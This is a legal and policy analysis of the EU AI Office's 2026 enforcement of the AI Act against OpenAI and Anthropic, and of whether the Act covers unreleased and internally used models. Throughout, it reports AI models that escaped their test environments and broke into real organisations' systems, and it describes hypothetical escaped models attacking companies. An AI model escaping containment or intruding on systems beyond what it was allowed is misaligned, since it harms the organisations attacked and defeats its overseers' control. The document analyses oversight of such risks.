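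Three days later, news reports of another interview with Virkkunen named recipients for the first time. According to Inside IT, she told a network of European news agencies that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had also received binding requests. The word "binding" fits the text of Article 91 better than the title "simple request", though it may be the news agency's paraphrase.

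Virkkunen also said that companies' warnings about their own systems might be partly marketing, but that companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market. The Act does not contain this rule. Under the Act, the provider decides whether to release a model unless the Commission intervenes.

On 14 October, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin (SPEECH/26/2150) that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, and again named no companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily,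 and the AI Office sent its requests after finding those documents insufficient.

#### When the two companies received their requests

By mid-October it was clear that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests, but the reports leave two possible dates.

They may have been among the companies that had received requests by 24 August. Virkkunen said that day that developers of the most advanced models had received requests, and the subjects she listed in October are largely the same as those she described in August. If they were among those companies, Regnier was simply unwilling to name recipients in September.

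The AI Office may instead have written to OpenAI and Anthropic separately in late September or early October. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had left out some providers with which it was in close dialogue, and Regnier used similar words about these two companies in September. Euronews reported that the Office read voluntary documents before sending requests, which also suggests this later timing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October.

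The later date seems more likely. If it is correct, the AI Office moved from talks to formal requests within about two months of gaining its powers. That would be consistent with its announced policy of using formal powers where voluntary discussions fall short. In October, the main legal dispute became whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing.

The formal requests also allow the Office to evaluate a model under Article 92 to check compliance if it finds the replies insufficient. It probably could not have done this on the basis of voluntary documents.

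### November: further questions

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, who summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur. A Commission spokesperson said that the questions concerned:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU had been affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response;
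- reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

The Commission asked about the number of incidents four months after the first disclosures, which suggests that it did not think it had a complete list. It had good reason for doubt, because the public learned of the RubyGems attack from outside researchers about four months after it happened.

The question about effects in the EU matters because the Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, and Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still trying to find out whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission could have a case without a European victim, since a provider must assess risks before they cause harm, but a fine would be easier to justify if the breaches had caused harm in the EU. The Graz case involved a European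 website, though the damage may have been slight.

The last question covers more than the incidents. A provider that cannot follow what its model is doing will have trouble detecting an escape or reporting it accurately, so the answers are relevant to several duties in Article 55.

It is unclear whether these were new formal requests. The questions resemble those that Stanciuc attributes to the October requests, so the two accounts may partly describe the same letters. If the Commission asked informally, the companies had no duty under Article 91 to answer.

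### December: the Commission assesses the replies

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc's article of 6 December, which relays the report, mentions no decision to open proceedings.

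Both companies had therefore answered. The quality of their answers is not public, nor is the number of replies from the other recipients. The AI Office could take a while to read them, because it had written to more than 30 companies and, according to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June.

The public record of the Commission's powers over models on 6 December 2026 was as follows.

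| Power | Publicly used? |
|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Yes, since 24 August |
| Structured dialogue | Unclear; the Commission held talks but did not describe them as a structured dialogue |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | No; ENISA tested two models separately |
| Orders to comply or to reduce a risk (Article 93) | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | No; the spokesman mentioned them on 11 September |
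| Binding commitments (Article 93) | No |
| Interim measures (Procedural Regulation) | No |
| Proceedings for a fine (Procedural Regulation) | No; Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing them |
| Fines (Article 101) | No |

The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so one could have begun in secret. This is unlikely for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests. There is also some evidence against an evaluation of other providers' models. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model, and Uuk's account of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions no planned evaluation. The next meeting is not due until early March 2027, though the Office could consult the Board in writing before then.

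The Commission can open proceedings for a fine without first evaluating the model. It could rely on the companies' replies and incident reports if these showed, for example, that a provider had never assessed the risk of a model escaping during tests. However, opening proceedings would apparently rule out interim measures in that case.

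## October 2026: do the powers reach models that have not been released?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models that providers place on the EU market. But the models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 did so while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. In October, legal experts told Euronews that the Act does not cover such tests. The Commission thinks it can act, at least when a model escapes. Whether the Act covers unreleased models affects how early the AI Office can investigate a dangerous model, and whether it can ever investigate one that a company keeps for itself.

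### The case against coverage

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a company that keeps a system to itself can still come under the Act. For models, the article mentions only "placing on the market".

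The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also supports the lawyers. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, and the Commission's powers to question, test and order changes all concern providers of general-purpose models.

Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act if it happens before the system or model reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The amendment of 8 July 2026 left both exclusions unchanged. It came before the attack on Hugging Face, so legislators had little reason to think about models escaping during tests.

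Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also said it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent entered service by escaping from a test.

Legislators can expressly cover a company's internal use of its own models. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). The EU Act has no such wording, and courts tend to interpret penalties strictly, so a company could expect to benefit from any real doubt about whether the Act covers internal use.

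### Duties that cover a model's whole life

The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 says that providers should evaluate a model with systemic risk "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Providers may also have to notify the Commission of such a model before its training ends. The legislators therefore expected providers to meet some of their obligations before release.

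The Code of Practice is more explicit. As Pistillo points out, its safety chapter calls for measures throughout a model's life cycle, including development before release. Signatories should continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so it would be awkward for them to argue that the law does not cover development before release.

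These texts still apply only once a model is released, because they describe what the provider of a marketed model should have done earlier. Suppose a model escapes during a test in May 2027 and goes on sale in the EU that September. From September, the provider needs a risk assessment that takes the escape into account, and the Commission can ask for the test records. It is much less certain that the Commission can also fine the provider for carelessness in May, because Article 2(8) excluded the test from the Act when it happened.

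Article 2(8) covers only activity "prior to" release, so it no longer protects the provider after that. Scannell's statement is therefore too broad if he meant to include later tests of a model already on sale.

#### New versions of a released model

Much then depends on whether the model under test is legally the same as the one on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as a single model. That rule favours providers when they update older models, but it also means that an unreleased version with much stronger hacking skills would count as already on the market if the provider had derived it from a released model. A model from a new pre-training run would still be outside the Act.

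A provider could object that guidelines cannot take away an exclusion the legislators granted. This objection has some force because developers now do much of their work by training existing models further, and the Commission's rule would leave that work with little protection under Article 2(8).

The point may be decisive for OpenAI. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a news article, reports that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the Commission can rely on the duties that already applied to Sol without settling the status of the unreleased model. It would need to know what each model did and whether both came from the same pre-training run. The attack also happened before 2 August, which is a separate obstacle to any fine.

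By December, the Commission seemed to be working on a theory of this kind. According to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

### The argument from escape

In October, a Commission official gave Euronews a different argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident had affected customers in the EU.

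This argument is weaker than the one from a model's life cycle. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers that place models on the market, and a model can affect the market without being placed on it. The Act uses market impact to define systemic risk, but that definition matters only once a model is covered. Placing a model on the market also requires "supply" in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone.

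The comparison with a virus does not help much either, because EU law regulates laboratories before anything leaks, through a 2009 directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms. Under the official's theory, a developer would have no duty to contain its model until containment had failed.

Article 2(8) might offer the Commission a better basis because, under its last sentence, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition hardly fits an agent that accidentally escapes its test environment and attacks a real company, though it might fit if the developer deliberately gave the agent internet access as part of the trial. Even then, the Commission would only have overcome the exclusion, and would still have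 to show that the model itself falls under Article 2(1).

There are good policy reasons to cover unreleased models. The European Commission lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks that providers must address, and both can arise before release. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific panel's experts raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported. If unreleased models are outside the Act, Article 55 does not require developers to report what those models do. But the legislators deliberately excluded research and testing, and a court cannot drop an exclusion merely because events have made it look unwise.

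### Internal use: Pistillo's four routes

Companies not only test unreleased models but also have staff use them for ordinary work, such as writing code or designing the next model. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment. It can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

In his memorandum of December 2025, written before the incidents, he examines four ways in which Article 2(1) might cover internal deployment. All four start from AI systems, and some are much stronger than others when applied to models.

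| Wording in Article 2(1) | How it could cover internal use | For AI systems | For models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" systems | A company supplies a system to its own staff in the EU | Strong | Only indirectly, through recital 97 |
| Providers "placing on the market" systems | A company supplies a system for use in its own business | Weak | Weak, although Article 2(1) uses the same words for models |
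| "Deployers" in the EU | A company's EU office uses the system | Strong, but brings only the duties of users | None |
| "Output" used in the EU | Staff in the EU use results from a system that runs abroad | Fairly strong | None |

The route through putting into service works for AI systems because the definition mentions "own use". The two routes in the lower half of the table also follow the text closely, but they give the AI Office little help in a case about a model. Counting as a deployer of its own coding assistant does not require a company to carry out a risk assessment under Article 55.

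The route through "placing on the market" would be the most useful because it could apply to a model directly. Pistillo argues that supply "in the course of a commercial activity" need not mean a sale. The EU's general guide to product rules refers to a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. He also notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

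He doubts this route because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Another difficulty is that, according to the general guide he cites, making a product available presupposes an offer or agreement between two or more persons. When a company gives a model to its own employees, there is no second party.

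#### From the system to the model

Pistillo finds a different argument more persuasive. Companies usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions, because a bare model could not do much useful work. Under recital 97, if a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A coding assistant for staff in Dublin could therefore bring the underlying model under Chapter V, even if no customer ever sees it.

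He adds that the opposite result would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

The argument is respectable, but it depends almost entirely on a recital. Pistillo cites the Court's judgment in case 215/88 that a recital may cast light on the interpretation of a rule, but the Court added in the same sentence that a recital cannot itself constitute a rule. Recital 97 therefore cannot bring internal use of models within the Act's scope if Article 2(1) does not cover it.

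The recital also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect the rights of natural persons. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even when the model is part of a system.

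The exception applies only if both conditions are met. A model that summarises meetings for the marketing department probably meets them. A model that writes most of the code for the company's next product may well be essential to that product, and so fall outside the exception. If an internal agent escapes and copies people's personal data, it affects their rights, so the exception might no longer apply. That would give the Commission's argument from escape some legal basis, though only for models already in internal use, and a company would learn of its duties only after the escape.

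#### The exclusions for research

Pistillo also considers whether the two exclusions cover internal use, and finds Article 2(6) narrow. It excludes only systems or models that a developer created specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else. Recital 25 treats research aimed at products separately.

To separate the two kinds of research, he borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and distinguishes it from research to develop products or processes. By analogy, Article 2(6) would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a system that improves a company's training methods.

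Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the General Data Protection Regulation counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research. But Article 2(6) exempts only models developed for the "sole" purpose of scientific research and development. Even under a generous definition of science, that would rarely cover a frontier model that its developer intends to sell, so the exemption is unlikely to protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

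Article 2(8) is the better defence. Pistillo reads it as covering the time before any deployment, whether internal or public. He leaves open which stages of development it protects, and the boundary is hard to draw in practice. Engineers who use a new model in their daily work are usually also finding out how well it works, so their employer could call the same activity testing or use.

### Three cases

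The table compares a narrow and a broad reading of the rules for models. Under the narrow reading, the rules apply only after a provider supplies the model to someone else in the EU. Under the broad reading, they also cover internal use in the EU, all testing of a model that has reached the market, and escapes that affect the EU market. All three models are above the compute threshold for systemic risk.

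| Case | Reading | Ask questions? | Test the model? | Order changes? | Fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never reaches the market | Narrow | Only to check duties for other models | No | No | No |
| | Broad | Yes, after an escape | Yes, if a copy still exists | Yes, but of little use | Possible in theory |
| Released model that misbehaves in an internal test | Narrow | Yes | Yes, the version on sale | Yes, for the version on sale | Only for failings that concern the version on sale |
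| | Broad | Yes | Yes, including the test version | Yes, for both versions | Yes, including for how it ran the test |
| Model used only by the provider's staff | Narrow | Only to check duties for other models | No | No | No |
| | Broad | Yes, if staff in the EU use it | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but negligence is hard to show |

#### A model that never reaches the market

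A developer trains a new model from scratch in California. During a test, the model escapes and disrupts the booking system of a hotel chain in Lisbon. The developer deletes it and never releases anything based on it.

The life-cycle argument fails here because no model reached the market. The Commission would have to rely on the argument from escape, which is weak. The Commission might allege that the developer failed to notify it of a model above the compute threshold, but the developer could answer that a company is a provider only of the models it places on the market.

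The Commission could still get some answers if the developer sells other models in the EU. It could ask how the test environment worked if the developer uses the same one for its released models, because the answer would help the Commission assess how well the developer manages those models' risks. It could fine the developer for a false answer. Article 92 gives the Commission no clear right to evaluate a model before release, although The Next Web wrote in August that it can. A developer can agree to such an evaluation, as OpenAI did when it offered access to a new model.

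#### A released model that misbehaves in an internal test

A provider released its model in the EU in March 2026. In October, its engineers test the model with the filters switched off, and it breaks into the computer systems of a payroll company in Rotterdam.

The Commission's case is strongest here. The model was already on the market, so Article 2(8) does not apply. The Commission can demand the test logs, evaluate the model for systemic risk and, if the evaluation raises serious concern, order safeguards. If it wanted to order a safer test facility, it would probably have to do so as one of these safeguards, because the provision giving it a general power to order compliance does not mention Article 55.

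A fine would require proof that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A break-in alone does not prove that, but it would if the provider had seen the model attempt one in earlier tests and done nothing.

If the engineers were testing an unreleased version, the provider would argue that Article 2(8) still protected their work. Whether or not that argument succeeded, the Commission could fine the provider if it ignored what it learned from the test about the version on sale.

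#### A model used only by the provider's staff

A company uses its strongest model only internally. Two thousand engineers in California and eighty in Dublin use it through a coding assistant to build the company's products.

On the broad reading, the company put the assistant into service in Ireland, so under recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market and the Commission has all its powers. The company would reply that a recital cannot extend Article 2(1), and that it uses the model only for internal processes. The argument about internal use is doubtful if the company's products depend on the model's code.

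The company could also end the Dublin office's access to the model. "Putting into service" means use "in the Union", so the broad reading would probably no longer cover the model, although the risk would be almost the same. If a company can escape the rules by removing access for only eighty people, the broad reading would not achieve much.

A fine seems unlikely in a first case because the Commission would struggle to show negligence under the *Deutsche Wohnen* test when even Pistillo calls the question open. The AI Office could instead use its powers over AI systems and inspect the Dublin office, but the bans and transparency duties it can enforce so far have little to do with a coding assistant.

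### What could settle the dispute

The Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026). Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it needs a suitable case, such as a challenge to a fine or to an order to reduce a risk. A judgment could take years, and if the Commission's first case concerns a model that was already on sale, the judges can rule on that model without addressing internal use.

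New guidelines would be much quicker. The Commission could explain when a version under test counts as part of a released model, and which internal processes it considers essential to a product. Companies could then plan, and a company that ignored the explanation would find it harder to deny negligence. Guidelines would also restrain the Commission, unlike an anonymous official's remark to a journalist. But they cannot bring a model under the Act if the legislators left it out, and the Court could reject them.

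The Act would have to be amended to settle reliably whether the powers reach a model that never goes on the market. The legislators could add internal use of models to Article 2(1), as California did in its law, or require developers to contain powerful models during tests wherever they plan to sell them. They would also have to decide who is responsible when someone other than the developer runs the test, because an evaluator is not a provider and so has no duties under Chapter V. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the scientific panel about loss-of-control incidents at independent evaluation organisations as well as at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

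No such amendment seems to be on the way. On 9 October, the day she met the panel, Virkkunen said the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Even if she changed her mind, the Parliament and the Council would have to agree, and the Commission could not use new duties to fine anyone for the incidents of 2026, because penalties cannot be retroactive.

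## Autumn 2026: the argument over evaluations, fines and market removal

While the Commission was reading the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, campaigners and some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) pressed it to test the companies' models and to be ready to fine the companies or take models off the market. Pressure from the other side came from the US government, which was already threatening tariffs over fines under other EU laws. The Commission preferred to work with providers as long as they cooperated.

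### Calls for full enforcement

In November 2026, three AI policy non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the EU's member states meet. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, along with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026 because Mythos and other new models became dangerously good at cyberattacks, and because developers lost control of AI systems that then attacked European IT systems.

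The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", which runs from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report about their models. They believe both measures would benefit European companies.

The European Council cannot order the AI Office to test a model, because the EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from governments. The European Council can offer money and political support if a case leads to a trade dispute. The Office can already take the next step, an evaluation, without that help.

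Another group of researchers and civil-society organisations had written to the Commission before its powers took effect, asking it to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks just because no incident had yet drawn attention to them.

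Criticism also came from the political centre. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. MLex (2026) reported in September that some lawmakers and legal experts wondered whether the Act itself needed an update to cover models still in testing.

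### The case for working with providers

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while it monitored the market. This approach has practical advantages, because the companies know far more about their models than officials do, and an engineer will probably explain a failure more openly in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked. It had also produced some results by the autumn. The EU had obtained access to Mythos, and both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before telling the public.

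Christoph argued in May for a gradual approach that providers would still notice. He suggested that the AI Office send routine information requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice, which would reveal gaps in compliance early. It could then use structured dialogues to obtain binding commitments. He warned that if the dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the Office wanted to avoid confrontation.

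The Office followed only part of this advice. It used its power to request information within weeks, but at first left out some of the providers it was already talking to. This reduced its workload. According to Soares, the Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team, and was waiting for the 2027 EU budget to approve 38 more.

Christoph and the letter writers agree on much of this. They differ mainly over what to do when a provider answers every question. Christoph would then seek commitments, whereas the November letter calls for evaluations as well.

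### Objections from industry and Washington

The large providers have been polite in public about the new powers. The Next Web quotes Tom Gordon of OpenAI as saying the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act, and Google as saying it would meet all applicable rules. Trade associations had objected more sharply earlier, during the consultation on the Procedural Regulation.

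European business is divided. In October, The54, a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists, published an open letter, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), whose first demand was "Simplification over Suffocation". It warned that Europe was falling further behind in talent, companies and technology. The letter is about regulation and investment in general, so it says little about how the AI Office should treat a provider whose model has escaped. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe had met the attack on Hugging Face with "silence".

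The US government's main complaint is that EU digital rules take money from American companies. In July, the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms. President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. He also threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. His administration also opposes international AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

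By July 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), worth €870 million in total, and €750 million of that fell on two Chinese marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress. These figures do not support the complaint that the EU fines mainly American companies. The complaint fits the Digital Markets Act better, because most of the companies it covers are American. The AI Act's rules for models apply to everyone who sells in the EU, and the August requests went to companies in Europe and Asia as well as the United States. But the largest fines would still fall on American groups, because they have the largest turnovers.

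### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is the closest precedent for the AI Act's model rules. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, which must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their own services, much as Article 55 of the AI Act requires of model providers. Under both laws, the Commission starts with information requests. The platforms' duties have applied since August 2023, so there is a record of how long cases take.

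The AliExpress case shows the usual sequence of enforcement steps. According to the European Commission's list of supervised platforms, the Commission first requested information from AliExpress on 6 November 2023 and opened proceedings on 14 March 2024. It fined the company on 20 July 2026. *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine* (Jahangir, 2026) gives the amounts of all three fines.

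| Platform | First request | Case opened | Fine | Time from request to fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | October 2023 | December 2023 | December 2025 | 26 months | €120 million |
| Temu | June 2024 | October 2024 | May 2026 | 23 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | November 2023 | March 2024 | July 2026 | 32 months | €550 million |

The Commission opened each case within about four months of its first request. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, as Bloomberg reported it might, it will match that pace. If the proceedings then take as long as they did in the earlier cases, a fine would follow between mid-2028 and mid-2029, by which time the companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

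Even that estimate may be optimistic, because the table contains only cases the Commission has finished. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took until 3 December 2026 to issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A case about a simple breach of the AI Act, such as a missing training summary, should take less time.

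A fine does not end a case either. *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that X is challenging its fine in court and that AliExpress said it planned to appeal. Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan, and *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan in October. Temu promised to tailor its risk analysis to its own platform and to better measure whether its safeguards work. It then had four months to produce an interim assessment, so it is too early to know whether fewer illegal products reach customers.

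The Commission could threaten Temu with periodic penalty payments if the company failed to act. It probably cannot do this to a model provider, so a fine under the AI Act may do less to change the provider's behaviour afterwards.

#### Companies that assess their own risks

Christoph argues that early proceedings under the DSA made platforms take their duties more seriously. The later cases are less encouraging. In the Meta case, the European Commission's preliminary findings were that the risk from scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest these findings, but if they are right, more than two years of open proceedings did not lead the company to solve a problem it had itself identified.

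The self-assessments by Temu and AliExpress had similar faults. Virkkunen said Temu's "underestimates concrete risks" (The Brussels Times, *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*). Stan (2026) explains in *AliExpress fine* that AliExpress judged its moderation by a single measure that made the results look better than they were. In its own tests, the Commission found that the platform had promoted illegal products to shoppers before removing them.

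These cases support the November letter's demand for independent checks, because the AI Act's most demanding duties also rely on companies to describe their own risks. Checking a model is harder than checking a marketplace, where an official can search for a dangerous toy like any other customer. To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, the AI Office needs specialists, a safe test environment and perhaps a version of the model without filters. The letter also mentions how much computation providers use. Outsiders can only estimate this amount, yet it determines whether the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

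Evaluating at least one model from each major provider every few months, even when the Office has no particular suspicion, would help with this. Evaluations would also become routine, so companies would have less reason to treat one as an accusation.

### Does American pressure work?

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had also applied to support X's case against its €120 million fine at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called making such laws the EU's "sovereign right" and said the Commission was ready to defend the fine. The General Court must first decide whether the United States has enough of an interest in the outcome to take part. If the court admits it, its arguments will carry no special legal weight, but the application makes the fine a dispute between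 governments.

Tariffs are the more serious threat because they can cost far more than any fine brings in. The EU exports more than €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so an additional tariff of one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year in duties, more than five times the fine on Google. European carmakers and winegrowers, who have nothing to do with AI, would bear part of that cost and complain to their governments.

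So far, the threats do not seem to have stopped the Commission from acting against American companies. It issued its findings against Meta in December, more than four months after Trump's warning, and sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the meantime. The threats may have more effect on new legislation. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report from late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

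The public record cannot show whether the Commission has dropped or softened a case because of the threats. If officials decide not to evaluate a model for fear of tariffs, nobody outside the Commission will know that they considered it. The Democrats' win in both chambers of Congress in the November midterms may have eased the pressure, but Trump remains president.

### Collecting a fine from a company abroad

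Elisabetta Righini of Sidley Austin told The Next Web, "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". The Commission can fine a US company, but whether it can collect the money depends on what the company owns in the EU.

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national authorities must enforce a Commission fine without re-examining the case. If a provider refuses to pay, bailiffs can seize its bank accounts or equipment in a member state. They can also collect money that customers owe the provider. If a German insurer owes it €2 million in licence fees, for example, a court can order the insurer to put that money towards the fine. These methods do not work outside the EU, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines and a Chinese court is unlikely to.

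Google has data centres, offices and many customers in the EU, so the Commission should be able to collect a fine from it. OpenAI and Anthropic own less in Europe, but they would probably pay after losing in court because they want to keep their paying customers there. A small foreign company that releases its model's weights free of charge might have nothing in the EU worth seizing.

Fines can be hard to collect from foreign companies. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of more than €90 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU data protection law applies to it and has apparently not paid.

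Requiring foreign providers to appoint an EU representative only partly solves the problem. Article 54 does not make the representative liable for the provider's fines, whereas the DSA expressly allows authorities to hold a platform's legal representative liable for breaches. The representative must also resign if it suspects the provider of a breach, so the AI Office could lose its contact in the EU as a case becomes serious.

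### Providers that keep models out of the EU

Companies can respond to regulation by releasing a product late in the EU, or never. Three well-known cases come from other laws.

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority had asked for more information about privacy.
- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act. It released them there in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch.
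- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its new multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, though they could still use products that others had built on the models.

Google and Apple came back within months, which suggests that the EU market was worth complying for. Meta excluded Europeans for longer, perhaps because it earned nothing directly from downloads and so lost little by doing so. These cases concerned privacy and competition, so they are only indirect evidence of how providers will react to the AI Office.

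If a provider delays a model's European release by two months to run more safety tests, the Act has worked as intended. A delay does more harm if the model is safe and the provider is only waiting for its lawyers to interpret an unclear rule, because European companies then have to compete without the model. Clearer guidelines would reduce such delays, and the Commission could issue them without giving up any of its powers.

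If a provider withholds a model from the EU market, the AI Office probably has no power over it, but the model can still attack a European company's systems over the internet. Very strict enforcement could therefore leave the Office knowing less about the most dangerous models. This is a good reason to avoid needless burdens, but a weaker argument against testing models that providers already sell in the EU, since a provider would have to give up existing customers to avoid the test.

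### When Europeans lose a model

The Commission itself would face a similar problem if it removed a model from the market. European hospitals, banks and software companies would lose a tool they had built into their work, while their competitors elsewhere kept it. Security teams would lose it too, and a model that is good at finding software weaknesses can help defenders as well as attackers.

European politicians already worry about depending on foreign models. On 14 July, a committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about US control over access to frontier models, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. If the EU ordered a model withdrawn, European users would lose access much as they would if the US cut them off.

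The harm from a removal depends on the alternatives. If the Commission withdrew one model and left the provider's previous version on sale, most customers could switch back within days, though they would lose some quality. If it removed all of a provider's models, customers would have to move to a competitor and test their products again. Some might choose an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, which would partly defeat the purpose of the order.

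### A fine or the loss of the market

The AI Act's maximum fine for model providers is lower than those in the two laws with which commentators most often compare it.

| Law | Maximum share of worldwide turnover | Maximum for a turnover of €30 billion | Example of a large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | 3% | €0.9 billion | None yet |
| General Data Protection Regulation | 4% | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion (Meta, 2023) |
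| Digital Services Act | 6% | €1.8 billion | €550 million (AliExpress, 2026) |

The difference has mattered little so far, because the Commission's recent fines are far below the limits. The fine on AliExpress was less than 0.5% of the annual turnover of its parent, Alibaba, which is about €120 billion. The fine on Google was about 0.3% of Alphabet's. A 3% ceiling would have allowed both. The higher ceiling may still apply to OpenAI in some cases, since Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. That law covers the risks of the service but not how OpenAI trains its models.

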